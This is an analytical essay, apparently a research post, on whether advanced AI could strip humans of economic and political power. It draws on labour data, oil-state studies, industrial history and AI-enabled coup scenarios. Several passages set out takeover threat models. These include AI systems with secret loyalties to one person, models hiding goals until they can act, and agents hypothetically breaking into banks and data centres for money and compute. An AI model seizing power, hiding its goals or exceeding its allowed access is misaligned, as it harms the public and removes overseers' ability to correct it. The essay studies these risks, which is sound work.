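The United States is a long way from a labour share of 10%. Official figures in the Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) put the share at 53.0% of business output outside farming, the lowest since records began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the previous quarter, which the bureau has evidently since revised upwards.

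A broader measure, pay and benefits as a share of all US income, has also fallen, from a peak of about 58% in 1970 to 49.6% in the third quarter, according to *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* in the Hindustan Times. At the average rate of decline since 1970, this share would take more than 250 years to reach 10%, or about 26 years at ten times that rate.

Workers' share of income began falling in the 1970s and fell faster in the 2000s, so AI can't explain most of the decline. Economists attribute it to cheaper computers, global trade, weaker unions and the growth of a few very profitable firms. The recent fall has been unusually steep, and company profits have reached a record 13.2% of domestic income, up from an average of 9% in the year before the pandemic. One investment strategist expects politics to limit how far the workers' share can fall. Jedlička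 thinks gradual scenarios leave out this kind of resistance.

Data on jobs are also hard to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues cite an estimate that 7.2 million American workers, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, though many other exposed workers could adapt well. Goldman Sachs analysts quoted in UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%* (2026) suggested that AI might displace 6–7% of jobs as it spreads, but would also create new ones. Employers added only 584,000 jobs in 2025, compared with 2 million in 2024, but tougher immigration policy has also slowed the growth of the workforce. Unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026. None of these figures resembles the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

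Economic growth is strong by ordinary standards. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put it at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the second quarter. Output per hour rose 2.1% over the year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). It has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

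Some of this growth comes from building AI rather than using it. Zahn explained in *US economy grew more in 3rd quarter than previously estimated* that spending on chips and data centres has raised US output, but many of the chips are imports, which the government subtracts when calculating output. A data centre adds to output while builders are working on it, even if the AI it runs never does anything useful. These figures therefore don't show how much AI's own work has added.

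Wages, profits and growth don't show who decides what the economy produces, so people could lose much of their power over those decisions before any of these measures reflected the loss.

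## How much loss of control over politics would be enough?

People who earned little could still vote to tax the owners of the machines and to limit what AI systems may decide. That protection lasts only as long as governments answer to citizens. Governments do this partly because of elections and partly because none has ever been able to run a country without the help of many of its people.

### Why governments answer to citizens

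A government needs money, much of which comes from taxes on people's work and spending. It needs soldiers and police to enforce its orders, and officials to run its courts, schools and tax offices. It also needs consent, because it could not afford to post a policeman beside every driver and shopkeeper.

*Gradual Disempowerment* traces many political rights to these needs. Countries had a reason to build schools if they wanted skilled workers, and to give ordinary people a say if they wanted motivated soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education and the rule of law helped turn autocracies into democracies after two generations. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, gives more weight to fear of revolution. Industrialisation broke up traditional ways of life and raised the threat of socialist revolution, and he argues that all the advanced economies built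 welfare states to prevent it.

People can influence even a government that holds no elections. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, clerks can delay an order they think unjust, and a long strike can empty the treasury.

### If AI supplied the money, the soldiers and the officials

If a government taxes all income at a flat 30%, workers who earn 55% of national income pay 55% of the revenue. If their share of income falls to 10%, they pay 10%, and the owners of machines pay the rest. A general strike would then do little harm to the budget, but one large AI company might do a great deal if it carried out a threat to move abroad. The government would also gain less from educating people or keeping them healthy.

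Replacing soldiers and police with AI would remove a different kind of influence. Today a government can't treat its people too badly without also hurting the families of the soldiers and police who guard it, but this limit wouldn't apply to a government guarded by autonomous weapons. AI surveillance could also help a government stop protests before they began, so people might lose revolution as a last resort.

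Officials do much of their work on computers, so they would be easier than soldiers to replace with AI. AI systems would work faster and cost less, and they would not take bribes or build a following of their own. Governments competing with rival states would find it hard not to use them. But citizens, who can question a human official, might need another AI system to make sense of an AI system's decision. If AI also drafted the laws, people might not understand them.

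Consent would then matter less, because governments rely on it mainly to avoid the cost of force. Carvalho expects that economic and political elites would have reason to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a basic income for people who had lost their jobs. He presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

The argument shows only that governments would lose one motive for serving people, not that they would stop. Pensioners do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Elections can constrain a government that needs nothing else from its voters, as long as whoever commands the police and the army accepts the results.

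### The evidence from oil states

Some governments are already funded largely by money that their citizens did not earn. Political scientists call them rentier states, and the usual examples are oil producers. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy observed that such governments could pay for themselves without taxing their people, which left them freer to buy off pressure groups and suppress dissidents. Later writers summarized the idea as "no representation without taxation".

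*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) predicts that states living on taxes from AI would lose their incentive to look after citizens, as it argues oil states have. But it describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Rulers of rich oil states often spend generously on their citizens, which may help them avoid sharing power.

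Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on oil and minerals, and in many of the tests they became more democratic. Haber and Menaldo followed each country over time, using data that went back as far as 1800, because oil states might be autocratic for reasons unrelated to oil.

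Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that the answer depends on the period. No country produced much oil before 1918, and until the 1970s a few foreign companies kept most of the profits. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. Governments then took over the industry and its profits. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of producers and five times the rate of large producers. Lall reached the same conclusion after correcting for missing data.

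The timing supports the argument about AI, because oil seems to have mattered only once the money went to the state. The effects of falling oil revenue support it too. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After fifteen years, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points out of 100 relative to the general trend among these producers. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy grew and elections became more competitive. But these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

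Other studies suggest that the effect is far from universal. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that it is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, oil producers in Latin America have become democratic, and oil may have helped some new democracies last. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined many earlier studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied a lot across regions and institutions.

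The most relevant evidence for today's democracies comes from *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy*, which compares 12 countries that had an oil boom with similar countries that did not. It reports that oil usually harmed democracy in the long run, but not in countries that were already highly democratic. Norway, for example, remained a democracy after it found oil. So the evidence suggests that money from outside the population helps autocrats stay in power, but it gives much less reason to think that such money brings down an established democracy.

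However, oil replaces only the taxes. Oil states still need people to serve as soldiers and officials, and Andersen and colleagues think that rulers spend much of the oil money buying the loyalty of the armed forces. A ruler with automated forces would not have to buy it. The oil states therefore don't show what happens when a government also stops needing soldiers and officials, and no country has yet been in that position.

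The token tax, a kind of robot tax, would not make governments need workers again, since the money would still come from machines. Its supporters sensibly want legislators to pass it early, while governments still have a reason to care about citizens. But a later government could repeal the tax or keep the money.

### How a few people could take power

Citizens might lose control of their government gradually, over decades. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes a faster route, in which a small group or even one person uses advanced AI to seize control of a country. The people most likely to do this are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies or projects. Davidson and his co-authors believe this could happen even in an established democracy.

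They start from the same dependence on people. A would-be dictator today has to persuade thousands of others to go along, and many of them can refuse, resign or warn the public. The report identifies three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle:

- **Open loyalty to one person.** A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that put his orders above the law.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside an AI project could build systems that appear to serve the public but covertly serve him. If those systems helped to design their successors, the loyalty could spread.
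- **Exclusive access.** A few people might control AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons.

Each makes the others more dangerous. For example, a company head with exclusive access to the best systems could more easily hide a secret loyalty from inspectors. The plotters might not need to control most of the armed forces, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that foreign enemies might be able to take over an automated army by hacking it, whereas a conventional attack could only destroy it.

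#### Objections

The scenario assumes that AI systems would obey. Developers could train them to refuse to help with a coup, just as they train them to refuse to help build a bomb. This would be a strong defence if it worked. But developers may also want versions that don't refuse, for testing and internal work, and a plotter inside the company could use those. Some people also worry about giving AI systems values so firm that nobody could later correct a mistake in them.

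A second difficulty for the plotters is that other people will have AI too. If several companies and countries had systems of similar quality, defenders could use theirs to detect or resist a plot. The danger is therefore greatest if one project gets far ahead, which Davidson and his co-authors think could happen once AI does most AI research. Armies will also be cautious about giving machines control of weapons. Davidson and his co-authors accept this but expect competition between countries to weaken that caution.

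Sienicki and Sienicki object more generally that concentrated power does not by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. Someone who predicts it has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that they would fail because strikes and civil disobedience lose their force when AI can do the strikers' jobs, and because the ruler could eventually replace even his own supporters. But this requires AI and robots that can run most of a country. A coup before then would leave the ruler dependent on people, as earlier dictators were.

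Safeguards might include outside audits, strong computer security and rules that prevent any one person from controlling the AI systems. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, warns that people in authority might remove safeguards that got in their way, and that badly executed countermeasures could backfire. A government that took control of AI companies to prevent a coup, for instance, might make it easier for its own leader to stage one.

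Davidson and his co-authors show that a coup of this kind is possible in principle. Their evidence is mostly reasoning about future systems, plus experiments in which researchers built models that hid their goals until they could act on them. These laboratory experiments are far from showing that someone could secretly control an army.

### Is rule by a few people human disempowerment?

Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for humanity's loss of influence over civilisation. On his definition, even a single dictator's whims count as human influence, so humanity would not be disenfranchised if a thousand people ruled the world through obedient AI. Bales also writes that a group that seized power with AI would disempower all other humans. This is consistent with his definition, which concerns humanity as a whole rather than each person.

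Counting the people who have a say in politics makes more sense for a comparison with industrialisation, because industrialisation changed politics by changing which people had a say. A measure that ignored this could not capture either the rise of democracy or its loss.

Rule by a thousand people should count as human disempowerment, because it would take political power from more than 99.9999% of the world's population. Carvalho argues that tyranny by the people who control AI may not be much better morally than the disasters people fear from AI itself, and asks who will control those people.

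A dictator's rule could also be hard to distinguish from a takeover by AI. A dictator who had removed every human adviser would have to trust his AI systems completely, with nobody left to check them. If they could overrule him at any time, and were using him because other governments preferred to deal with a person, he would be a figurehead, though outsiders might be unable to tell.

### Undoing the rise of democracy

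On Muehlhauser's figures, 0.69% of people lived in democracies in 1800. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, put the share at 26% at the end of 2025, or 2.2 billion people. They work with V-Dem, a project at the University of Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to rate countries. If the share fell back to its level in 1800, the number of people in democracies today would be:

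0.69% × 8.2 billion ≈ 57 million

About 2.1 billion people would therefore lose their say in who governs them, including children who will be able to vote later. If industrialisation caused only half of the rise, as it may have, about one billion people losing their say would match its effect.

The recent decline in democracy makes this number questionable as a threshold. According to Nord and colleagues, 50% of the world's people lived in democracies in 2005. The share has since fallen by 24 percentage points, almost half of the rise since 1800, although the figures for 1800 and 2005 come from different datasets. Yet hardly anyone would say that the world has been through half of an industrial revolution in reverse.

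This is partly because the share exaggerates sudden changes. When a very large country such as India or Indonesia falls just below the threshold for democracy, its whole population is counted as living in an autocracy. A graded score of liberal democracy, weighted by population, has fallen by 30% from its 2003 peak, which is serious but less dramatic.

People in these countries also still have ways to regain power, which completes the explanation. Their governments need them to work, pay taxes and join the army. Nord and colleagues report that 70% of autocracies that begin to democratise succeed. If AI took away those ways to regain power, the same fall in the share would be a much larger loss.

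The share also doesn't measure the influence that the 6 billion people who already live in autocracies could lose. They can't vote their rulers out, but they can strike, protest and refuse to cooperate. If rulers no longer needed them, they would lose this influence, but the share would not change. The figure of 2.1 billion is therefore too low for a world in which AI had replaced soldiers and officials everywhere.

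### Elections without influence

A country might also keep holding elections after they had stopped mattering. Ministers could ask AI systems which laws to pass, have the systems write them, and rely on the systems to explain what the law was. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a version of this in which people are growing rich and vote for whichever candidate offers them the most, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what everyone else hears and believes.

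This should count as a loss of power, even if voters are content. V-Dem's definition of electoral democracy requires elected officials to hold power in fact, so a parliament that could only approve an AI system's decisions would not meet it. In practice, though, experts might not notice the loss. They can detect some kinds of decline even while elections still work. In the United States, V-Dem's score for the legislature's ability to restrain the president fell by a third in 2025, while its scores for elections stayed stable. But Congress and the president argue in public, and an AI adviser's influence could be much harder to see.

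Some uses of AI in government would leave voters in control. A useful test is whether a party elected on a promise to replace the government's AI systems could do so. If it could, voters would have delegated work but kept their power. The election would have decided very little if the systems or their owners could block the replacement, or if the state would collapse without the systems.

Voters may never try to take back control from AI, so nobody would learn from ordinary election results whether they could. Governments could find out in advance by checking whether officials can still run essential services without a particular AI system, and whether a court order to switch it off would take effect.

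### One country, one great power, or the whole world

Suppose a small group used AI to take permanent control of a democracy the size of Italy. About 59 million people would lose their say, or about 3% of the 2.1 billion. It would be a disaster for them, and it might be worse than earlier dictatorships if the rulers no longer needed human soldiers or workers. But most of the world's people would keep whatever political power they had. Some citizens could leave, and other countries could pressure the regime or help its opponents. The takeover would have a far smaller political effect than industrialisation did.

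A coup in a great power is harder to judge because its effects could spread to other countries. The United States has 343 million people, about 16% of the 2.1 billion, so a coup there would also fall short if it affected only that country. Germany and Russia both came under dictators in the twentieth century, but democracy still spread across much of the world afterwards.

This time, a loss of political control in one country might also affect others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the country with the best AI could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. If two economies double every year and one is a year ahead, the leader stays twice as large. If growth speeds up, the gap widens. Suppose each economy doubles in its first year, triples in its second and quadruples in its third. The leader is twice as large as its rival when the rival starts, three times as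 large a year later and four times as large the year after that, although both follow the same path. Davidson and his co-authors think that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to begin with a coup in the country that led in AI.

A coup in a great power would match industrialisation only if the new rulers could then dictate terms to most other countries. They might fail, because rivals could copy the technology or form an alliance, and several rivals have nuclear weapons. If the new rulers succeeded, people elsewhere might keep their parliaments but lose control over anything the dominant power cared about, much as people in colonies did.

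A worldwide loss of political control would match industrialisation and probably exceed it. It would undo two centuries of democratic gains and leave no free country where people could flee or seek help. It would also leave most people with less influence than they had in 1750. Kings and emperors then did not hold elections, but they depended on peasants for food and taxes and on soldiers to obey orders, whereas rulers with AI that could fill these roles would need almost nobody.

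A reasonable threshold therefore has two parts. The share of people worldwide with an effective say in government would have to fall to around 1%, whether or not elections continued, and rulers would have to be able to manage without everyone else's cooperation. The recent decline of democracy shows why the first part isn't enough by itself. Rulers' need for cooperation has allowed people to end dictatorships before, and AI could remove that need.

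## Would a loss confined to some people or some decades be enough?

The economic and political thresholds both assume a worldwide loss that is hard to reverse. Industrialisation took power from some people and gave it to others, and some of the losers, or more often their grandchildren, later regained it. Industrialisation can therefore help in judging smaller or shorter losses.

### How European rule spread

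The economic historian Philip Hoffman said in a Caltech interview, *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?*, that Europeans had taken over at least 35% of the world before 1800. In an article for Time, he put the share at 84% by 1914.

These figures measure land rather than people, and they exaggerate how much Europeans ruled in 1914. The 84% includes former colonies in the Americas, most of which had governed themselves for decades (daviddarling.info, *imperialism in the 19th century*). But a country could lose control without becoming a colony. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, a review of Hoffman's book, Turchin argues that China and the Ottoman Empire were not truly independent, and points to China's two Opium Wars.

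Hoffman credits the conquests to gunpowder weapons, which let a small force control a large population. European weapons improved unusually fast because rulers could raise heavy taxes for war, lived close enough together to copy an enemy who built a better warship, and could learn from their mistakes in each war. He does not think industrialisation explains the conquests. Britain was only starting to industrialise when Europeans already held their first 35%, and the rest of Europe was no richer than China or South Asia.

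The timing supports Hoffman's argument for the period before 1800. The argument is less convincing for the nineteenth century, when the European share more than doubled as Europe industrialised. Industrialisation probably caused part of that expansion, but it would be wrong to attribute all of it to industrialisation.

### India's lost industry

India came under British rule and lost most of its share of world industry in roughly the same period. Clingingsmith and Williamson (2005), in *Mughal Decline, Climate Change, and Britain's Industrial Ascent*, reproduce estimates of world manufacturing output by the economic historian Paul Bairoch:

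| Year | India | China | Developed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 24.5% | 32.8% | 27.0% |
| 1800 | 19.7% | 33.3% | 32.3% |
| 1830 | 17.6% | 29.8% | 39.5% |
| 1880 | 2.8% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| 1913 | 1.4% | 3.6% | 92.5% |

A country's share can fall because other countries grow faster. Bairoch therefore also estimated how industrialised each country was per person. India's score fell from 7 in 1750 to 3 in 1860 and 2 in 1913, while Britain's rose from 10 to 64 and then 115. So India lost industry in absolute terms too.

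Indian nationalists such as Jawaharlal Nehru blamed British rule. The colonial government let British cloth into India with almost no tariffs and did little to help Indian manufacturers. Between 1701 and 1722, Parliament had passed laws that shut Indian cloth out of the English market, but Indians under colonial rule could not shut out British cloth.

Clingingsmith and Williamson think the decline of India's cloth industry began earlier and inside India. After the Mughal empire broke up in the eighteenth century, the states that replaced it often took half the harvest or more, and their wars drew men and bullocks away from farming. Droughts also became more common, rising from about one year in ten in 1735 to more than four in ten by 1813. Grain became expensive, and because workers lived close to subsistence, their money wages had to rise with it. Indian cloth then lost its price advantage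 while most British weavers and spinners were still working at home. British factories and cheaper shipping became the main cause only after about 1810.

The evidence for the early period is thin, because the wage series behind this argument covers only thirteen dates between 1595 and 1870, and only one between 1751 and 1810. By Bairoch's estimates, India's share of world manufacturing output fell by about 7 percentage points by 1830 and about 15 more by 1880, although much of the later drop reflects growth elsewhere. Both causes probably mattered, so industrialisation explains only part of India's loss.

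Many of the people affected were women. In one part of Bihar, in eastern India, the share of people who depended on industry fell from about 22% in 1809–1813 to 8.5% in 1901. Most of the loss was in cotton spinning, which women did at home in the afternoons.

### Handloom weavers and British wages

Industrialisation also took power from workers in Britain. Handloom weavers wove cotton cloth at home. When spinning machines made yarn cheap in the 1780s, manufacturers needed many more weavers and had to pay them well. By some accounts, weavers in the best years earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

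The weavers' pay then fell from 240 old pence (20 shillings) a week in 1806 to 99 in 1820, and its buying power more than halved, according to Acemoglu and Johnson's *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (2024). By the 1830s weavers seem to have worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for even less. Yet about 240,000 people were still weaving by hand in 1820, because there was little other work. Cotton factories employed only about 11,000 weavers that year.

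*The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2016) places the collapse somewhat later, in the 1820s. Britain had only about 14,000 power looms in 1820, so machines can hardly explain the whole fall in pay by then. Pay also fell because weaving was easy to learn and the number of handloom weavers had grown by almost a third since 1806.

Allen argues that the weavers' high wages helped bring about the power loom, which then replaced them. The first commercially successful power loom was only about half as fast as a good weaver, but it was profitable because the labour it saved was so expensive. Workers can therefore have strong bargaining power shortly before they lose it.

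Besides money, weavers lost control over their work. At home they had chosen their own hours, but in a factory the owner controlled the machines and set the working conditions. Fewer than 10% of British men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain as a group. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester to demand political reform, and the authorities broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

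Voth, in *Culture and the Great Escape*, describes an account of industrialisation in which factory rules, clock time and strict schooling trained people to obey. He thinks it complements the more familiar account about science and invention. But O'Brien, in *Was the British Industrial Revolution a Conjuncture in Global Economic History?*, traces an earlier loss, the steady decline in peasant families' control over land and labour across the centuries before the factories.

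Other British workers also gained little at first. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compares output per worker with real wages, meaning wages adjusted for the cost of living:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Up 46% | Up 12% |
| 1840–1900 | Up 90% | Up 123% |

On Allen's figures, the labour share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to about half by the middle of the nineteenth, and recovered by 1900. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, thinks workers did much better. Nicholas Crafts agrees with Allen that living standards rose more slowly than output, but finds that the labour share changed little. Wages roughly kept up with productivity when measured against the prices of what workers made, but fell behind it when measured against the prices of what they bought.

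Even on Allen's figures, the labour share stayed far above 10%. Employers still needed workers, and that gave workers some power when they demanded the vote.

### How workers gained the vote

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elite did this mainly to prevent a revolution. The elite could have offered poor people money instead, but poor people had good reason to expect payments to stop once the danger had passed. With the vote, they could set taxes themselves in later years too.

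In their model, a revolution is possible only in some years, and an elite that keeps power pays the poor only in those years. Suppose people value next year's money at 95% of this year's. A permanent right to tax the rich is then worth 20 years of payments. If *q* is the probability that a revolution is possible in any given year, a promise to pay whenever one threatens is worth:

1 + 19*q* years of payments

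If a revolution is possible in one year out of ten, the promise is worth only 2.9 years of payments, so poor people might revolt unless they got the vote. If it is possible in nine years out of ten, the promise is worth 18.1 years of payments and might satisfy them. A constant threat of revolution can therefore produce welfare payments without democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party, created a welfare state.

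If a revolution is never possible, the elite in the model pays nothing and never extends the vote. Rulers with AI soldiers and workers could be in that position, so the British precedent gives little reason to expect people to regain power from them.

Income inequality in England and Wales fell after the reforms. The Gini coefficient rose from 0.400 in 1823 to 0.627 in 1871, then dropped to 0.443 in 1901. A growing number of skilled workers also contributed to the fall. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably helped widen the vote. They also assume that an elite can't take the vote back once it has granted it. That was a reasonable simplification for nineteenth-century Britain, but the recent decline of democracy shows that it is not always true.

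These reforms came too late for most of the weavers, since one who was 20 in 1806 would have been 81 in 1867. Indians waited until 1947 for independence.

### Would a partial loss be enough by itself?

Industrialisation was transformative even though some people gained control while others lost it. AI could likewise cause a transformation in which only part of humanity lost control. But a partial loss would not necessarily be enough by itself. Industrialisation qualifies because of all the changes that came with it, including longer lives and higher incomes. If power looms had ruined 240,000 weavers and changed nothing else, their effect would not have been comparable to that of the invention of farming.

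Colonial rule is a harder case. Suppose Europeans had conquered just as much land without industrialising. World averages for income and life expectancy might have changed little, but people on several continents would still have lost control of their governments for generations. As with a complete loss of control to AI, whether that would be transformative depends on whether self-government matters apart from welfare.

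The same degree of loss could be more serious under AI systems, because no human would gain what the colonies had lost.

### A loss that ends after thirty years

Suppose AI systems took complete control of the world in 2040 and people regained it in 2070. If people regained it only because the systems eventually broke down, the loss of control could have been practically irreversible for most of that time. It would be broad, since the systems would decide nearly everything important. It is less clear whether its effects would be extreme enough.

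If people went back to roughly the lives and institutions they had before, the loss would resemble the disasters Muehlhauser studied, none of which changed the long-run trends. British wages grew very slowly for about sixty years, which now looks like a delay before a much larger rise.

However, the effects of lost control can last longer than the loss itself. AI systems might spend thirty years using up minerals, moving populations or teaching children that people should not govern themselves. Someone who was 40 when the systems took over would be 70 at the end, so few people who had run a ministry or a power grid would still be working. Former colonies had similar trouble. According to Caltech, European domination is linked to poverty and slow growth in many countries that have long been independent.

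A thirty-year loss would therefore be enough only if it left changes of industrial scale that people could not undo. A worldwide loss lasting about a century would be hard to dismiss even if people later recovered fully. Britain took about that long to get from its first spinning factories in the 1770s to the reform of 1884, so the loss would last as long as much of Britain's industrial transition. This is only a rough guide, and it is hard to apply while a loss is happening. Weavers in 1820, for example, could not have known that wages would recover.

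### A loss on one continent

A loss confined to one continent could affect almost 60% of the world's people if it happened in Asia, nearly a fifth in Africa and less than 1% in Oceania. If AI systems took permanent control of Africa, about 1.5 billion people would lose their say, fewer than the roughly 2 billion needed to match the rise of democracy.

The severity of such a loss depends on more than the number of people affected multiplied by the number of years it lasts. If everyone in the world lost control for one year, the total would be 8.2 billion years of life without control, the same as if 82 million people, about the population of Germany, lost control for a century. But Germans would still have free neighbours who could help them, which nobody would have in a worldwide loss.

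A permanent loss confined to Africa would be practically irreversible and could have extreme effects on the people there. But if life elsewhere carried on much as before, the loss would lack breadth and so fall short of industrialisation.

The loss might not stay on one continent, though. European control spread from about a third of the world's land to more than four-fifths in little over a century. AI systems with a continent's mines, factories and power stations could expand in the same way. They could also dictate terms to countries they never occupied, as Britain did to China. People who disagree about this case would mostly disagree about how well the rest of the world could defend itself.

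### A loss of military control only

AI systems might also take over one kind of decision everywhere. If they permanently controlled every armed force while people decided everything else, the change would be irreversible and perhaps extreme, but it would mainly affect one part of life. On Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's scale, it would be only narrowly transformative.

Military decisions are unusual because whoever makes them can overrule those who make other kinds of decisions. According to Hoffman, better weapons were enough for Europeans to take over societies that were about as rich as their own. If AI systems controlled all medical treatment, they would affect people's daily lives more than armies do, but a government could still send police to shut them down, which it could not do if the systems controlled the police and the army.

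How much people lost would depend on what the systems used force for. If they only stopped invasions, people would have lost control of one very important decision and kept the rest. If they also used force to protect their own position or to get resources, parliaments could pass only the laws the systems allowed. The loss would then be close to complete, even though it had started with the army.

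### A trillion dollars of damage

Carlsmith's fourth premise describes a much smaller event, one that causes more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars. World output was about $97 trillion that year, so $1 trillion is about 1% of it. At 3% annual growth, the world economy adds that much in about four months.

Suppose AI agents at several companies broke into banks and data centres to get money and computing power. Repairs, theft and lost business might cost $1 trillion before engineers shut the agents down. This would be one of the worst technological disasters in history, but people would still run their governments, armies and companies, so the change would be neither irreversible nor extreme. The same $1 trillion could also come from a thousand separate incidents costing $1 billion each, none of which came close to threatening human control.

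A logarithmic scale can make such damage look closer to catastrophe than it is. On Stix and colleagues' scale, $1 trillion in damage would score about 81 out of 100, although the damage that scores 100 is 550 times larger.

The argument does not depend on this figure, which is a convenient marker. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates Carlsmith's premises without a dollar amount, going directly from the claim that some AI systems will seek power to the claim that this will lead to permanent human disempowerment.

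Damage of this size could still lead to something larger. AI systems that kept some of the money or computing power they had taken could use it to get more. The same fault might exist in millions of copies of a system, and companies might keep using the system because their rivals did. Carlsmith says he focuses less than some other writers on very sudden jumps in AI ability or on one actor taking over the world, so his argument allows for many systems gaining power gradually.

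India's history also shows that a large loss of control can come with only a modest transfer of money. Net payments from India to Britain peaked at about £1 million a year between 1784 and 1792. Clingingsmith and Williamson put this at less than 2% of Britain's industrial output and probably about the same share of India's. Those payments alone would badly understate India's loss of control, because the East India Company, a British trading company, was becoming the ruler of much of the country.

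A costly incident could also make disempowerment less likely. Governments that had ignored warnings might restrict dangerous systems, and engineers would learn how the failure happened. Afterwards, it would be most useful to check whether people had recovered everything the systems took and could prevent a repeat. If not, the dollar cost would be a poor measure of how serious the event was.

### Eight cases compared

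In the verdicts below, influence over society counts as valuable in itself, alongside income and health. Someone who counts only welfare would judge fewer cases comparable to the industrial revolution.

| Case | Degree | Scope | Duration | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers lose their bargaining power | Medium: they lose control over pay and hours | Low: about 240,000 workers | Medium: the rest of their working lives | Not enough |
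| AI power-seeking causes $1 trillion of damage, and people repair it | Low: people keep their institutions | Medium: many countries and companies | Low: months or a few years | Not enough |
| AI systems control the world for thirty years and leave no lasting effects | High: nobody can overrule them | High: nearly everyone, on all major decisions | Medium: thirty years | Not enough |
| Europeans conquer most of the world without industrialising | High: colonies lose control of government and trade | High: most of the world's land | High: several generations | Disputed |
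| AI systems permanently control Africa and expand no further | High: nobody there can overrule them | Medium: nearly a fifth of the world's people | High: permanent | Not enough |
| AI systems permanently control all armed forces | Disputed: it depends on how they use force | High: every country, though formally only one kind of decision | High: permanent | Disputed |
| A thousand people rule the world through obedient AI | High: everyone else loses any effective say | High: almost everyone | High: permanent | Enough |
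| AI systems take complete control and keep people comfortable | High: nobody can overrule them | High: nearly everyone, on all major decisions | High: permanent | Enough |

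## When does power-seeking AI become possible and affordable?

A complete loss of control to AI would require systems able to take control and keep it. Carlsmith's first premise is that by 2070 it will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems, which combine advanced capability, planning and strategic awareness. Possibility and financial feasibility are separate conditions, and a system can meet both before anyone uses it.

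A system is possible once people could build it, whatever the cost. It is financially feasible once its returns would make it affordable to build, and deployed once people use it for real work. For example, sending people to the Moon has been possible since 1969, and a government has paid for it, but there are no commercial passenger flights there.

AI companies use new models for their own work first, so a model can be in use before the public has heard of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, treats catastrophic harm from customers' use as less likely than catastrophic harm from use inside the company. A model could therefore do damage before it is released.

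### A test of affordability

Developers pay to build a system once, but users pay each time they run it. AI is the cheaper choice for a task if:

cost per attempt ÷ success rate + cost of checking < cost of human work

Dividing the cost per attempt by the success rate accounts for failed attempts. If each attempt costs $10 and half of them work, each success costs $20 on average. This assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If a model fails a particular task every time, paying for more attempts won't help.

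The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, recently published results that suit this test. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to find out whether AI could break into a well-protected system. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Using the median as a rough average, the cost per success is:

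$168 ÷ 1.00 = $168

Checking the result adds little to the cost, because it is easy to see whether the model got in. At an assumed $100 an hour, $168 would pay a human expert for about 1 hour and 40 minutes. An expert would almost certainly need longer, since AISI spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it.

Twelve successes don't prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. At that rate, each success would cost about $215, which hardly changes the comparison. The price is also falling quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had a median cost of $429.

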